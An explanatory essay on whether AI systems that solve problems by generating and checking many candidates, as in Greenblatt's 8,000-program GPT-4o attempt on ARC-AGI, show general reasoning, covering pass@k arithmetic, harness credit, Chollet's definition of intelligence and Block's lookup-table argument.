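# Does solving problems by search show general reasoning in AI, and what follows for the danger of capable systems?

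## What search, understanding and general reasoning mean here

Many of the strongest results in artificial intelligence come from search, in which a system produces many candidate answers and keeps one that passes a check. Programs have worked this way since the 1950s, but the candidates now usually come from a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers disagree about what such success shows. Some think a system that needs thousands of tries has not reasoned in any general sense. Others think trying well-chosen candidates is most of what reasoning consists of, in people as well as in machines. A third view is that the danger of such systems depends mainly on what they get done and the resources they need to do it.

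Suppose a language model writes 8,000 short programs for one hard puzzle, nearly all of them wrong. A script discards every program that fails on the puzzle's worked examples, and a program that survives produces the right answer. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) had OpenAI's model GPT-4o solve puzzles in roughly this way. Whether the system has reasoned depends partly on facts about the system and partly on what "reasoned" means, and it is easy to argue about the meaning while believing one is arguing about the facts.

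### An ARC puzzle

Greenblatt's puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must apply the rule to produce the output grid, including its size. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten colours. The solver has two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an attempt wrong.

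People can usually state the rules in a sentence. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) shows two from ConceptARC, a simpler collection in the same format. One rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid containing several. The other is to output a one-cell grid in the colour found in the middle of the input. People see the grids as pictures, while language models usually get them as tables of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour.

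Solving a puzzle requires no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children have, such as what counts as an object, what is inside what, and how to count. Every puzzle follows its own rule, because Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format and makes the rules harder. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people need an average of about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the example pairs with small games whose goal the player has to work out. It scores systems on action efficiency, which is how few moves they take to solve a new game compared with people.

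There are too many possible output grids to find the right one by guessing cell by cell. Even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible colourings, and a ten-by-ten grid has 10^100. So Greenblatt had the model write programs, each a guess at the rule, which a computer could test on the worked examples.

### The parts of a search

Any search has a space of candidates, a generator that proposes them, and a checker that tests whether a candidate is right. In Greenblatt's case, the space is the set of Python programs that turn one grid into another, the generator is GPT-4o, and the checker is the set of worked examples. For a programming task, the checker may be a set of unit tests, which run the code on known inputs. For a mathematical proof, it may be a program such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. In chemistry, it may be a laboratory test.

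Search is useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls this the asymmetry of verification and, like much of the literature, calls the checker a "verifier". Many of the verifiers it covers are neural networks trained to score a final answer or each step towards it. Such a verifier can make systematic errors, and a search that relies on it will then favour answers that merely look right.

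People often speak of brute-force search and guided search as two different things. They are better thought of as regions of one scale, and a natural measure along it is how often a single candidate turns out to be right. Near the brute-force end, the generator tries candidates with little or no information about which are likely to work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the price of beating the original ARC puzzles in that way, with no AI at all, at over 100 million programs per puzzle. People, by the same account, consider a handful of possibilities. If one counts in powers of ten, 8,000 tries lies roughly halfway between. (The comparison is loose, since the three solvers do not solve the same share of the puzzles.)

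The choice of search space can also guide a search. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, used brute-force search, but only over programs built from a library of hand-crafted operations. The choice of those operations had already excluded nearly every program one could write. Pure brute force is rare in practice, so it is worth asking where human knowledge went into any system described that way.

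### Forms of search in current systems

All the forms below use test-time compute, the computation a system does while solving a problem rather than during training. The simplest form draws many independent samples, where the model attempts the same problem, say, a thousand times, its answers vary by chance, and a check or a vote selects one.

A model can also search within a single answer. So-called reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate text in which they try an idea, test it, drop it and go back. Chollet and colleagues quote one such chain, in which Claude Opus 4.5 notes that its solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and turns to "alternative arrangements". The length of these chains varies widely. On the same ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode built for longer reasoning,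 used 138,000. Because the same network generates and checks the candidates, it is hard to say how many the system tried.

Revision after feedback is a third form. A program runs the candidate, shows the model what went wrong, and asks for a better version, often for many rounds. The code that does this is part of the harness (or scaffolding), which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model. A harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, as a test of the model and harness together. Asking whether the model reasoned may therefore give a different answer from asking whether the whole system did.

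The largest searches use teams of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once on a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Some groups of agents tried to prove the conjecture and others tried to refute it. Between rounds, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents had a solution after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens of output. Translating the argument into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Lean certified the result only at the end, so the agents had to judge their partial ideas by other means.

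When test-time compute can vary this much, a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much compute was used. ARC Prize argued in 2024, writing about OpenAI's first reasoning models, that accuracy rises with the compute allowed, so a comparison of two systems needs to report compute alongside the scores.

### Counting the tries

For independent samples there is an exact way to relate tries to success. Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each try. It fails one try with probability 1 − p, and fails k independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of the k tries is correct, which researchers write as pass@k, is what remains:

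pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, a single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Chance of success per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 8,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 55% |
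| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.008% |

The most important comparison is in the bottom row, where eight thousand tries make a weak generator a fairly reliable solver but barely help a blind one.

The formula requires each attempt to be an independent draw from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so it doesn't apply to revisions or to agents that read each other's messages. The probability p also applies to a single problem, while a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. If a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves one half the time and never solves the other, its average success on one try is 25%. Putting 25% into the formula predicts 94% after ten tries, but the true figure is 50%, and more tries can't raise it above that.

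Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger batch of n attempts, c of them correct. Using c/n in place of p gives a figure that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) instead uses 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the share of all groups of k attempts from the batch that contain at least one correct attempt. With one success in five attempts and k = 2, it gives 40%, while using c/n gives 36%.

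Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, even if nothing can identify which one. It can also be high for an unreliable system. Anthropic contrasts it with a stricter measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

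### Three meanings of understanding

Someone who says that a search system doesn't understand its problem may mean that it needed too many tries, that its success won't transfer to new problems, or that it has no internal model of how the problem works. These failings often go together in people, so we rarely distinguish them in everyday speech, but a machine can have one without the others.

An old puzzle about a chessboard makes this concrete. Cut off two diagonally opposite corners, so that 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the board? They cannot. The two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. A program that tries all arrangements will also arrive at "no". It transfers, in that it works on any other board small enough for it to finish, but it needs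 a vast number of tries and contains nothing like the argument about colours. A lookup table with the answer stored in it needs one try and is useless on the next board. The person who has noticed the colours has an internal model, and with it gets both the economy and the transfer. (How that person came to think of colours is another matter, and may itself have involved some search.)

A right answer alone does not show that a system has an internal model. On the ConceptARC puzzle about the middle colour, Beger and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a quite different rule: find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. That rule fits all the worked examples and produces the right output, but it could easily fail on a new grid. A model can also give the intended rule and still produce the wrong grid. When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as images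 and could run code, it gave the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

The third meaning has a philosophical literature behind it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, which lets one handle novel circumstances. They reserve "principled understanding" for a network that has stopped relying on memorised facts and found a compact mechanism that ties them together. They also argue that one network can hold such mechanisms alongside crude shortcuts, in which case whether it understands depends on the task. None of this requires consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the human,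 experiential kind. Only the functional kind is at issue here.

In this dispute, general reasoning means the ability to solve kinds of problems one was not prepared for, so it requires transfer. One of the main disagreements is whether it also requires efficiency. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at new tasks. Others count solving an unfamiliar problem as reasoning even if the method is inefficient.

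### Capability risk

Capability risk is the danger that comes from what a system can do, whatever its aims or its users' aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, observes that the abilities that make AI systems useful also create new risks. For example, a system that writes working code can help to write malware. Malware that took 8,000 drafts does the same damage as malware that took one, so how a system succeeded may seem irrelevant to judging its danger.

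One reason to ask how a system succeeded is to predict how it will do on other tasks, since an evaluator can only test a sample. If it succeeded because it had a good internal model of, say, how networks fail, we would expect some of that success to carry over to tasks where it gets no feedback on whether an attempt worked. We would expect it to do worse on those tasks if it had succeeded by trying thousands of things against a checker. The report describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

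The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. An attacker who can probe a system a thousand times unnoticed needs only one success, so the relevant number is pass@k. If the first failure would alert the defenders, the relevant number is p, the chance of success on a single try.

Finally, Greenblatt argues that tests should allow systems plenty of compute, because a method that can do a task at ten times the price of human labour will probably cost far less within a few years.

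## The 2024 experiment that gave GPT-4o 8,000 tries per puzzle

In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team whose program solved 85% of a hidden set of ARC puzzles. They thought progress towards general AI had stalled. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even children can do ARC puzzles, but that language models fail at them because the puzzles resist memorisation.

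Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His colleague Buck Shlegeris was sure he could beat the existing record on ARC-AGI with current language models. Greenblatt spent six days and about $40,000 in GPT-4o fees on the attempt, and published the result as *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. Much of the later dispute about search and reasoning centred on this post, partly because people could accept all its numbers and still disagree about what they meant.

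### How the method worked

Greenblatt first gave GPT-4o each puzzle as both images and text, because the model read images badly. It could not extract the colours from grids larger than 12 by 12, and it was poor even at 8 by 8. One text version gave every cell a spreadsheet-style label such as A7. Another grouped neighbouring cells of the same colour into shapes, and a third listed the cells where the output differed from the input.

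The prompt also contained handwritten examples of someone working out a rule step by step, planning the code and then writing it. Greenblatt wrote one set of examples for puzzles where the grid changes size and another for the rest. The prompt was about 30,000 tokens long. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, compares that length to a 50-page master's thesis.

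GPT-4o replied with some reasoning and a Python program. Greenblatt collected about 5,000 of these replies per puzzle, using four variants of the prompt, and ran every program on the puzzle's worked examples.

If fewer than 32 programs got the examples right, the system moved on to revision. It chose the 12 failed programs whose outputs came closest to the correct ones. For each, it showed GPT-4o what the program had produced and what it should have produced, and asked for a repair. The most promising program got 384 repair attempts, the next got 288, and so on down the list, for about 3,000 in all.

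Last came a majority vote. Every program that passed the examples produced an output for the test grid, and the three most common outputs became the answer. (Keeping to the contest's limit of two guesses would have cost Greenblatt two points.)

The replies averaged about 600 tokens, so 8,000 of them come to 4.8 million tokens for one puzzle. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt mistakenly gives the total as 480,000, a tenth of that.

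### The scores and the scaling curve

The system solved 50% of a random sample of 100 puzzles from the public test set. It solved 72% of 100 easier puzzles from the training set, which Greenblatt had set aside while developing the method. With samples this small, the standard error is about five percentage points.

Greenblatt also reported how the test score grew as the method did:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Test score |
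|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All four prompts | 5,120 | 37% |
| All four prompts, plus revision | about 8,200 | 50% |

Revision added 13 points using about 3,000 programs, while the same number of fresh samples would have added two or three. Greenblatt was surprised by how much revision helped.

With the best prompt and no revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points to the score. If GPT-4o had the same chance of success per try on every puzzle, the score would rise from 10% to 90% in under five doublings, according to the formula for pass@k. The slow, even rise means that the chances differ enormously from puzzle to puzzle, and that each doubling brings roughly another 3% of the puzzles within reach.

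Greenblatt used the curve to estimate the price of higher scores. Revision fixed about 20% of the puzzles that sampling had left unsolved, so if sampling alone solves a share s, the full method solves

s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

With s at 37%, this gives the observed 50%. Reaching 70%, Greenblatt's guess at how typical online workers would do on the test set, requires an s of 62.5%. The best prompt solved 34% with 2,048 programs, and gaining the other 28.5 points would take nine or ten more doublings. Greenblatt's own figure is 2^21 programs, or about 2 million, per puzzle. The estimate assumes that revision keeps fixing a fifth of the failures at any scale, which Greenblatt called dubious. The straight-line trend must also flatten eventually, because the share solved can't exceed 100%.

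By the same arithmetic, reaching 85% would take somewhat over 100 million programs, which is very close to ARC Prize's figure for brute force. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explicitly ties that figure to "an approach like Greenblatt's", so it is better read as an estimate for a guided search than for a blind one. A blind search over Python programs would need far more.

With 128 programs per puzzle, the system solved 26% of the puzzles, about half its final score with less than a sixtieth of the tries. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog had said that 5,000 programs looked more like luck than reasoning, and that a similar result with under 500 would be more convincing if the system also competed with people on the private puzzles. Greenblatt responded with an updated version that reached 36% with about 256 programs and only two guesses, which changed the commenter's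 view "to a non-significant degree".

### The claim to a record

The post first presented its score of 50% as a new state of the art, against a previous best of 34%, but the two scores came from different sets of puzzles. ARC's thousand puzzles are divided into four sets, and in June 2024 nobody had tested all three of Greenblatt's method, the previous record-holder and a group of people on the same set.

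| Set | Greenblatt's method | Previous record-holder | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training (400, easier) | 72% | not reported | about 85% |
| Public test (400) | 50% | 52% | no figure at the time |
| Semi-private (100) | 43%, added later | not reported | not reported |
| Private (100) | not run | 34% | 97% and 98% (two people) |

A team called MindsAI scored the 34% on the private set. Greenblatt's program could not run there because it had to call GPT-4o, and the contest forbids internet access. On the public test set, where the two could be compared, the MindsAI method had scored about as well as Greenblatt's. When a reader pointed this out, Greenblatt agreed and said he would not have claimed a record had he known. He edited the text of the post, but its title still includes "SoTA".

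The comparison with people had the same fault. The familiar 85% human score is for the training set, so it should be compared with Greenblatt's 72%, which makes the gap 13 points rather than the 35 between 85% and 50%.

ARC Prize then opened a second leaderboard for methods that need internet access, with a $10,000 limit on fees and a new semi-private set of 100 puzzles. Greenblatt's method scored 43% there with 2,048 programs per puzzle. That was the leaderboard's best result for a while, though it was a different record from the one in the title.

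The new score also suggests that GPT-4o did not rely much on remembered solutions. Memorization was a more serious worry, because the public puzzles are on GitHub and GPT-4o might have seen the solutions in training. Chollet and colleagues report that the method scored 42% on the public test set and 43% on the semi-private one. If GPT-4o had relied much on memory, we would expect a drop like that of another entry, which fell from 63% to 48%.

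### Three claims that cannot all be true

Greenblatt wanted to test something Chollet had said about language models, namely that they are frozen once training ends and learn nothing while in use. It is true that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during use. But a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt and apply it, which researchers call in-context learning. Whether that deserves the name "learning" was the point at issue. In view of the result, Greenblatt argued, one has to reject at least one of these:

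1. A modest score on ARC, such as 50% on the test set, requires "at least a little runtime 'learning' on each problem".
2. Selecting from a moderate number of programs, such as 6,000, doesn't count as learning in the usual sense of the word.
3. "Current LLMs never 'learn' at runtime", and in-context learning isn't real learning.

If scoring 50% requires learning, and the selection wasn't learning, then the model must have done some learning, which contradicts the last claim. Greenblatt rejects that claim. Picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would fail, so the model must have come fairly close to the right rule before any selection.

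Chollet's position fits better with rejecting the claim about selection. In remarks that a commenter quoted under the post, Chollet classed the method as program synthesis, in which a neural network guides a discrete search. ARC Prize later wrote that a single run of a model is limited to "reapplying memorized programs", and that adaptation to a new task comes from generating and combining many attempts. On this view, the whole system adapts to each puzzle, but the model alone does not. The result also counted less against Chollet's theory than some readers supposed. According to Chollet and colleagues, Chollet had suggested in 2019 that neural networks guiding a program search could solve ARC.

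There is also hard evidence against the claim that ARC requires learning. The entries to the 2020 contest, which used brute-force search and no language model, together solved 49% of the private set. The best single entry of this kind has since reached 40%. Greenblatt foresaw this objection and thought it applied much less to a search over ordinary Python, where nobody has built special grid operations in advance. That seems right, but it narrows the argument. Although ARC itself does not require a model that learns, solving half of it with a few thousand programs in a general-purpose language requires a generator that makes good use of the examples in each puzzle.

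A forum commenter who writes as JWS thought this wasn't learning, because the weights never change. JWS kept the third claim but admitted that giving up either of the other two was uncomfortable. Greenblatt replied that the network's internal activity changes as it reads, and that if this doesn't count as learning, neither does a person holding something in mind for under a minute. By this stage the two sides hardly disagreed about what the system does.

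Greenblatt responded similarly when a reader called the method "fancier brute forcing" because people consider far fewer candidates. He accepted the observation and called it "a difference in degree rather than in kind". People who think intelligence is a matter of efficiency may still consider a difference of several powers of ten decisive.

### Who solved the puzzles?

Others thought GPT-4o was getting credit that belonged to Greenblatt. A reader of Redwood Research's blog found it odd to attribute the intelligence to GPT-4o and not to Greenblatt's cleverness in "reshaping the problem to be easier". Another wrote that a person had studied the benchmark and devised a method that "offloads some of the workload to GPT-4o". JWS went further and argued that the harness had been the hard part. Mitchell also objected to the amount of human engineering in the prompts and doubted that the method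 did any abstraction.

Greenblatt's own figures put a rough price on that engineering. To reach 37% with the first prompt alone would have taken about 43,000 programs per puzzle, and the best prompt needed about 4,000. To reach 50% with the first prompt and no revision would have taken 1.5 million, against the 8,000 or so that the finished system used. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that six days of human work saved a factor of nearly 200 in compute. (Even the first prompt contained handwritten reasoning, so the saving over no engineering at all was presumably larger.)

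Greenblatt accepted some of the credit and compared the rest of the work to teaching. A child left alone in the woods would never learn to program, yet we don't say that a programmer's teachers write the programs. Much of the effort had gone into making up for GPT-4o's poor vision, and a blind person would also need help with coloured grids. But Greenblatt conceded that a system built around a person can leave nothing interesting for the person to do, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether this system left anything interesting for GPT-4o to do.

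Greenblatt did not work out the rules for any of the puzzles in the final test, which limits how much credit he can get for solving them. The 100 scored puzzles did not overlap with those used for development, and each had its own rule. The prompts explained how to approach an ARC puzzle, but something else had to find the rule for each one.

An obvious way to test how much the model contributed is to put a weaker one in the same harness. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, the forum writer egg_syntax (2024) had taken the result as some evidence that tools and a harness can make up for a model's weaknesses. But in the dispute over credit, egg_syntax argued that if the intelligence came from Greenblatt, a less capable model should do equally well, and surely it wouldn't. Greenblatt expected GPT-2 or GPT-3 to score almost nothing, since they can hardly write code, and expected a smaller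 drop in score for a model only somewhat weaker than GPT-4o. Neither reported running the test.

If the score collapsed with GPT-3 in place of GPT-4o, that would show that the harness cannot solve the puzzles without a capable model, which refutes the strongest version of the complaint. But it would not show which of the model's abilities mattered. GPT-3 would fail because it writes broken Python, and we would learn nothing about whether GPT-4o infers rules. Swapping the harness has a similar limit. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set with a plain prompt and one attempt, against 43% in Greenblatt's harness. The higher score therefore depended on the harness, but this does not show that the harness supplied the reasoning.

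A controlled version of both swaps now exists. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran the language model DeepSeek V3.2 on the 400 public test puzzles, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. When it answered directly, it solved 15.5%. They then built a harness in which some agents describe patterns in the grids and others turn the descriptions into programs. When the programs fail on the examples, an agent can send out new explorers with notes on which ideas to rule out. The same model now solved 67%, with two guesses, and the cost rose from $0.002 to $0.62 per puzzle. On 99 of the puzzles, they repeated the comparison with a second model, Qwen3-235B:

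| Model | Direct answer | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 55% |

Moghe and Chin conclude that the harness, not the specific model, drives the improvement. The table partly supports this, since both models gained a great deal. But the harness added 37 points to Qwen's score and 55 to the other model's, turning Qwen's two-point lead into a 15-point deficit. How much the harness contributes therefore depends on the model, so subtraction can't divide the credit between them. Since both models are strong, the comparison also doesn't test the predicted collapse of a really weak one.

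In practice, most changes alter more than one thing at once. Later in 2024, Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* described a system that beat Greenblatt's score on the semi-private set, 53.6% to 43%, with at most 500 programs per puzzle. Berman used one of Greenblatt's prompts, but also switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added several rounds of revision. With a plain prompt, Claude scored 14% and GPT-4o scored 5%. The smaller number of tries might therefore reflect a better generator, a better harness or both. Berman concluded that language models only make educated guesses and cannot deduce anything.

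Asking how much of the harness would work on a different kind of problem is more useful than asking who deserves the credit. Running code, checking it against examples and asking for repairs are useful for almost any programming task, but lists of coloured shapes are useful for little besides ARC. Greenblatt noted that sorting the puzzles into more categories, each with its own prompt and tools, would probably raise the score but somewhat defeat the point of the test. We would learn more about generality by testing the same model and harness on a different task than from either of the swaps people argued over. Nobody tried this with Greenblatt's system in 2024, and one commenter doubted that the system could handle varied tasks without a person to adapt it.

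Greenblatt wrote under the post that the result should change someone's mind mainly if they had believed that models of this type cannot learn or reason about new problems at all. The post had also predicted, with 70% confidence, that three top engineers could get GPT-4o past typical online workers on the test set for under $100 per puzzle, given a year, $10 million of compute and the ability to train the model further. A reader objected that this would merely fit the model to the test. Greenblatt agreed that solving ARC in that way "wouldn't indicate general intelligence", and added that ARC probably doesn't track general intelligence very well, and tracks it even less well when any method is allowed.

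## The view that success by search is not general reasoning

Greenblatt's admission that a team could tune a system to beat ARC without making it generally intelligent is close to the argument Chollet made when he introduced ARC five years earlier. People who hold this view can accept every score and proof that search has produced, but they doubt that a right answer found by trying a great many wrong ones is good evidence of how the system would do on a different kind of problem.

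### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates skill, how well a system does a task, from intelligence, how efficiently it acquires new skills. In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program got its strength from programmers who worked out how to represent the game, and it can't do anything else. Developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like, with unlimited training data or by building in their own knowledge, and the final score doesn't show how well the system would have done without that help.

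Chollet turns this into a formula. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters and how likely each course of training is, it comes to:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning the task, so repeated or useless data don't count. Generalisation difficulty is how much the real solution differs from the simplest one that would have worked in training, given what the system started with.

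Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that points above zero are "true". But a new point at −0.1 is also "true", so the rule fails. A program that stored both original points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled the new point correctly. If the simplest rule had worked for the new point, the generalisation difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the system's intelligence however well the system performed.

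Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task that is equally difficult for both, and both start with 10% of the solution. The first needs experience worth another 20%, and the second needs 50%. Adding the starting 10% gives denominators of 0.3 and 0.6, so the first system counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

### What the formula leaves out

Chollet's formula has no term for computation. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one could add, but leaves them out because information seemed the most useful thing to focus on. The formula's measure of information also excludes computation, because it is the length of the shortest program that produces something, however long that program takes to run.

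Greenblatt's system tested its 8,000 programs per puzzle on the same few worked examples. Rejecting a program brought in no information about the puzzle that the examples didn't already contain, so under this formula the tries don't count as experience. A blind search through every possible program would add no experience either, and it might even rank above GPT-4o because it starts with less prior knowledge. Likewise, the axioms and the statement already determine whether a mathematical proof is valid, so a billion rejected attempts add no experience. Tries count as experience only when they bring in information from outside, such as a laboratory result or the effect of a move in an unfamiliar game.

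Chollet's own sketch of an ARC solver is in fact a program search. It generates candidate programs in a specially designed language, ranks them by a criterion such as simplicity, and runs the best three. So the 2019 paper doesn't support the claim that searching is the opposite of intelligence. It does support a complaint about where the useful knowledge came from: the special language, the handwritten prompt, or the enormous text collection on which a language model trained. (Even there, Chollet counts only the part that is relevant to the task.)

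Anyone who wants to count the number of tries against a system therefore has to add computation to the definition, and there is a good reason to do so. In 1979 the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described intelligence as a means of preventing an "exponential explosion of search". If each further step in a problem multiplies the possibilities by ten, ten more steps multiply them by ten billion. A system that solved a five-step problem by trying everything will fail at fifteen steps, while one that had noticed some structure in the problem may not. The number of tries is thus evidence of how far an ability extends, as well as of what the computation costs.

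In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence, one speaker doubts that so broad a concept can be reduced to efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet claims little more than that, and says explicitly that he is not trying to give the one true definition.

### A machine that looks up every reply

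An older argument concerns how a system produces its answers, which no score could reveal. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that passes a one-hour Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers writes down all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining how a particular person would reply. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine repeats this search after each message from the judge, using only recorded conversations that match everything typed so far.

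The machine would converse perfectly but have, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies would belong to the programmers. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Similarly, a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other looks like a genius only to people who don't know his method.

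Nobody could build the machine. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour-long conversation has room for a hundred of them, the programmers would have to handle 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block foresaw this objection and thought it irrelevant, because even an imaginary machine that conversed sensibly without intelligence would refute the claim that "intelligent" simply means "able to converse sensibly".

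The size of the table is very relevant to claims about machines that might exist. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, allows a conversation of up to 10^20 bits, which is longer than any two people would need. The table of replies is still finite, so nobody can show that a computer can't pass the Turing test in principle. But the table would be much too large to fit in the observable universe. Someone who thinks computers can't pass must therefore argue about the memory or time a computer would need.

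Aaronson also describes a reply that several critics had made to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the test and understand nothing. They said that Searle's argument makes it easy to imagine something as simple as a giant table of replies. A program small enough to exist can't have stored every reply, so we would have to explain its success by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this account, a program's compactness is evidence that it understands. Aaronson finds the reply "extremely interesting" but declines to endorse it, because whether something has a mind would then depend on the difference between two rates of growth in the computing resources it needs.

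Block replies that anyone who requires an intelligent system to avoid an explosion of search is setting a condition on its inner workings, and so already accepts that behaviour isn't enough. The condition is also awkward, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is allowed, a cut-down version of the table might qualify, but if it isn't, people might not qualify. The two arguments are compatible, though, because Block's is about what intelligence is and the argument from compactness is about how we might recognise it in a machine we can actually run.

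Block's argument shows that a good answer can come from a bad method, but it gives no particular reason to think that search by a language model is a bad method. Block's machine only repeats lines that someone wrote for it, and Block treats a pun as borrowed if a programmer had already thought of it. By contrast, GPT-4o wrote programs for puzzles whose solutions it had probably not memorised, and OpenAI's agents found a Navier–Stokes proof that nobody had written down. Block also allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be fully intelligent.

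### Inferring the method from the answer

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, applies the same lesson to benchmarks. Inferring general reasoning from a high score is a fallacy, because other things would also produce a high score. Roitblat imagines a way to beat the ARC benchmark in which a computer generates possible grids and people label each one with the transformations it could illustrate. The model then only has to report the labels, because the people have done all the abstraction.

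Bongard problems are a similar case. These visual puzzles show two sets of six drawings, and the solver has to say what feature all the drawings in the first set share and all those in the second lack. A developer named Kharagorgiev replaced that open question with a choice between two images, one of which matched the first set. He also pretrained a network on a million images built from 24 kinds of basic shape. The network then did passably well. Roitblat argues that most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's, because deciding how to represent the problem was the hard part.

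Roitblat calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt", and it is a serious difficulty for the claim that success by search shows general reasoning. A search needs a set of candidate solutions and a test of success. Both are available in chess and formal mathematics, but for a problem such as how to respond to climate change, much of the work is deciding what would count as a solution, and people usually do that before the computer starts.

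Roitblat is right that success never logically proves how a system succeeded. But we often infer causes from effects by ruling out alternatives, and Roitblat calls for experiments designed to do that. Melanie Mitchell has been working on the same problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, and recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. Correct answers alone could not reveal how Hans produced them. By changing the conditions, a psychologist found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was reacting to small unconscious movements that told it when to stop.

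In the ConceptARC study led by Beger, Mitchell and colleagues examined the rules that models stated as well as their answers. Claude Sonnet 4 got a right answer from an unintended rule, as one would expect on this view. But o3 sometimes stated the intended rule and still produced the wrong grid, so a score based on the grids alone can also understate a model's ability to abstract. Stated rules aren't conclusive either, since a model may describe one method and use another.

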